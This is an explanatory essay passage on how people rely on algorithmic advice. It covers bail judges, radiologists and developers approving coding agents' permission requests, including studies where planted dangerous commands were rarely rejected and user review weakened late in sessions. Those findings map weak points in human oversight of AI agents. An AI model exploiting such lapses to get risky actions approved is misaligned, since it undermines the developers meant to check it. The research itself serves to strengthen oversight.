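Measuring a judge's accuracy is difficult because researchers see outcomes only for the defendants the judge released. A detained defendant can't miss a court date or commit a new offence outside. This selective-labels problem would make a naive comparison of the judge and the algorithm useless, because nobody knows what would have happened with defendants the judge detained but the algorithm would have released.

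To deal with this problem, Angelova and colleagues developed quasi-experimental methods that use differences between judges in place of a designed experiment. For example, a court might randomly send 100 defendants with the same risk score to a strict judge and another 100 to a lenient one.

1. The strict judge releases 60 people, and 6 of them miss court or get arrested.
2. The lenient judge releases 80, and 12 do.
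3. The two groups were alike on average, so the 20 extra releases led to about 6 extra failures, a rate of 30%. This gives an estimate for people of the kind that only the strict judge detains.
4. With many judges, researchers can extend the pattern to a judge who releases everyone. If the remaining 20 defendants also failed at a rate of 30%, the total would be 18 failures per 100.

Researchers repeat this for each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have performed alone, which they can compare with each judge's record. The last step is the weakest, because the people whom even lenient judges detain may be riskier than the rest. Judges may also differ in skill as well as strictness, which would distort the comparison. The result is an estimate for groups of defendants, so it can't show whether a particular override was right.

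The radiology experiment avoided the problem by having specialists judge every X-ray, whatever the first radiologist had decided. That isn't an option for bail, where experts can't determine whether a detained defendant would have come back to court.

### Blame and public scrutiny

Judges may follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that such a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime.

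In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so closer public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more without noticeably improving how they used it.

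Both results make it harder to measure trust by counting how often people follow advice. A judge could have the same opinion of the algorithm in October and December and still follow it more often in October.

### Developers approving the actions of coding agents

By default, many coding agents ask the developer's permission before taking certain actions. The request works as advice because the agent has already judged the action worth taking.

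Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The rejected plans show that users don't simply agree to everything, but a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature.

About 62% of users have at some point told the agent to stop asking about shell commands or switched off permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

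Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. However, people who reach 750 sessions may have been more permissive from the start, which could explain part of the difference.

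Some of this extra freedom may be justified. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users who knew the subject well had successful sessions about twice as often as novices, and each of their instructions led to more than twice as many actions. However, Anthropic judged success from transcripts and didn't observe whether the software worked in practice.

People who carefully check one part of an AI agent's work don't always check the rest as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than others, so knowing about the danger isn't enough to make people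 check. The data are self-reported by volunteers, and developers who take more risks may also be more likely to hear about incidents.

### What an approval rate leaves out

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show over-reliance, because nearly all the requests may be safe. The automated reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe approves about 99% of requests, and fatigue or boredom can't explain its rate.

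Suppose two developers each review 10,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. Both reject 300, so both have an approval rate of 97%. One developer's rejections include all 10 dangerous requests, while the other rejects requests at random and will probably catch none. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, without ever running it. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. By comparison, ordinary users reject 3% of all requests. The testers therefore noticed danger to some extent at first, but late in a session they were barely more likely to reject a dangerous command than users are to reject a typical request.

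This is much better evidence of over-reliance than the approval rate, but it has limits. Anthropic published it to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them, and they might take more care with their own files. Low stakes don't explain why they got worse as sessions went on. Tiredness might explain it, or the testers who had long sessions might have differed from those who had short ones.

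Some of them may have looked at the command and not understood it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information: it showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a script called "setup.py", for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. Someone who reads that request carefully and still approves it needs a clearer request more than a reminder to pay attention.

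Separating these cases would take several kinds of data:

- how often people reject planted dangerous requests, and how often they reject safe ones
- whether the same people recognise the danger when they have time and nothing else to do
- what happened after a random sample of real approvals
- how much harm a wrong approval would have done, and whether anyone could have reversed it

The last item affects whether careless approval is a mistake. If reading a request properly takes 20 seconds, one request in a thousand is dangerous, and careful reading catches half of those, a developer spends about 11 hours reading for each dangerous action they stop. That time is very well spent if the action would have deleted a company's customer records, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file.

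### Where the workplace and the laboratory disagree

When researchers measured professionals' judgments with and without AI, they found that professionals underweighted its advice much as people in laboratory experiments do. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found this underweighting both in a new experiment and in a re-analysis of radiologists' data. Acceptance rates from hospitals and laboratories aren't directly comparable because they cover different cases. Radiologists in the hospital system came to accept 88% of flagged embolisms, but that figure includes all the embolisms they would have found anyway. Advised people in the ten pooled datasets followed only 34% of correct advice, counting only cases where they had first reached a different answer.

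The findings on change over time are harder to reconcile. People in the dots experiments kept discounting good advice through hundreds of trials, whereas hospital radiologists rejected fewer flags and developers handed over more approvals as they gained experience. Workload is a likely reason. Weighing the advice was the whole job in the dots task, but a developer who stops to read a command is putting off other work, and the effort-cost model predicts that people check less when checking takes more effort. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) support this explanation, suggesting that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

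Fear of liability can lead professionals to give AI advice more weight or less. A radiologist who fears being sued for a missed disease might accept an AI's warnings and ignore its reassurances. Agarwal and colleagues looked for this pattern and didn't find it. Radiologists lowered their estimates of the chance of disease when the AI rated it as very unlikely. But the study used old cases, so the radiologists couldn't be sued over them. The bail studies, which examined real decisions, suggest that people do respond to who will be blamed.

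Feedback at work is scarcer than in most laboratory tasks, and it is one-sided. A judge hears when a released defendant commits a crime, but never finds out that a detained defendant would have caused no trouble. A developer who blocks a command rarely learns whether it would have done harm, and developers rarely see anything bad follow an approval. Judges can therefore learn from experience to detain, and developers to approve, whether or not the advice has improved.
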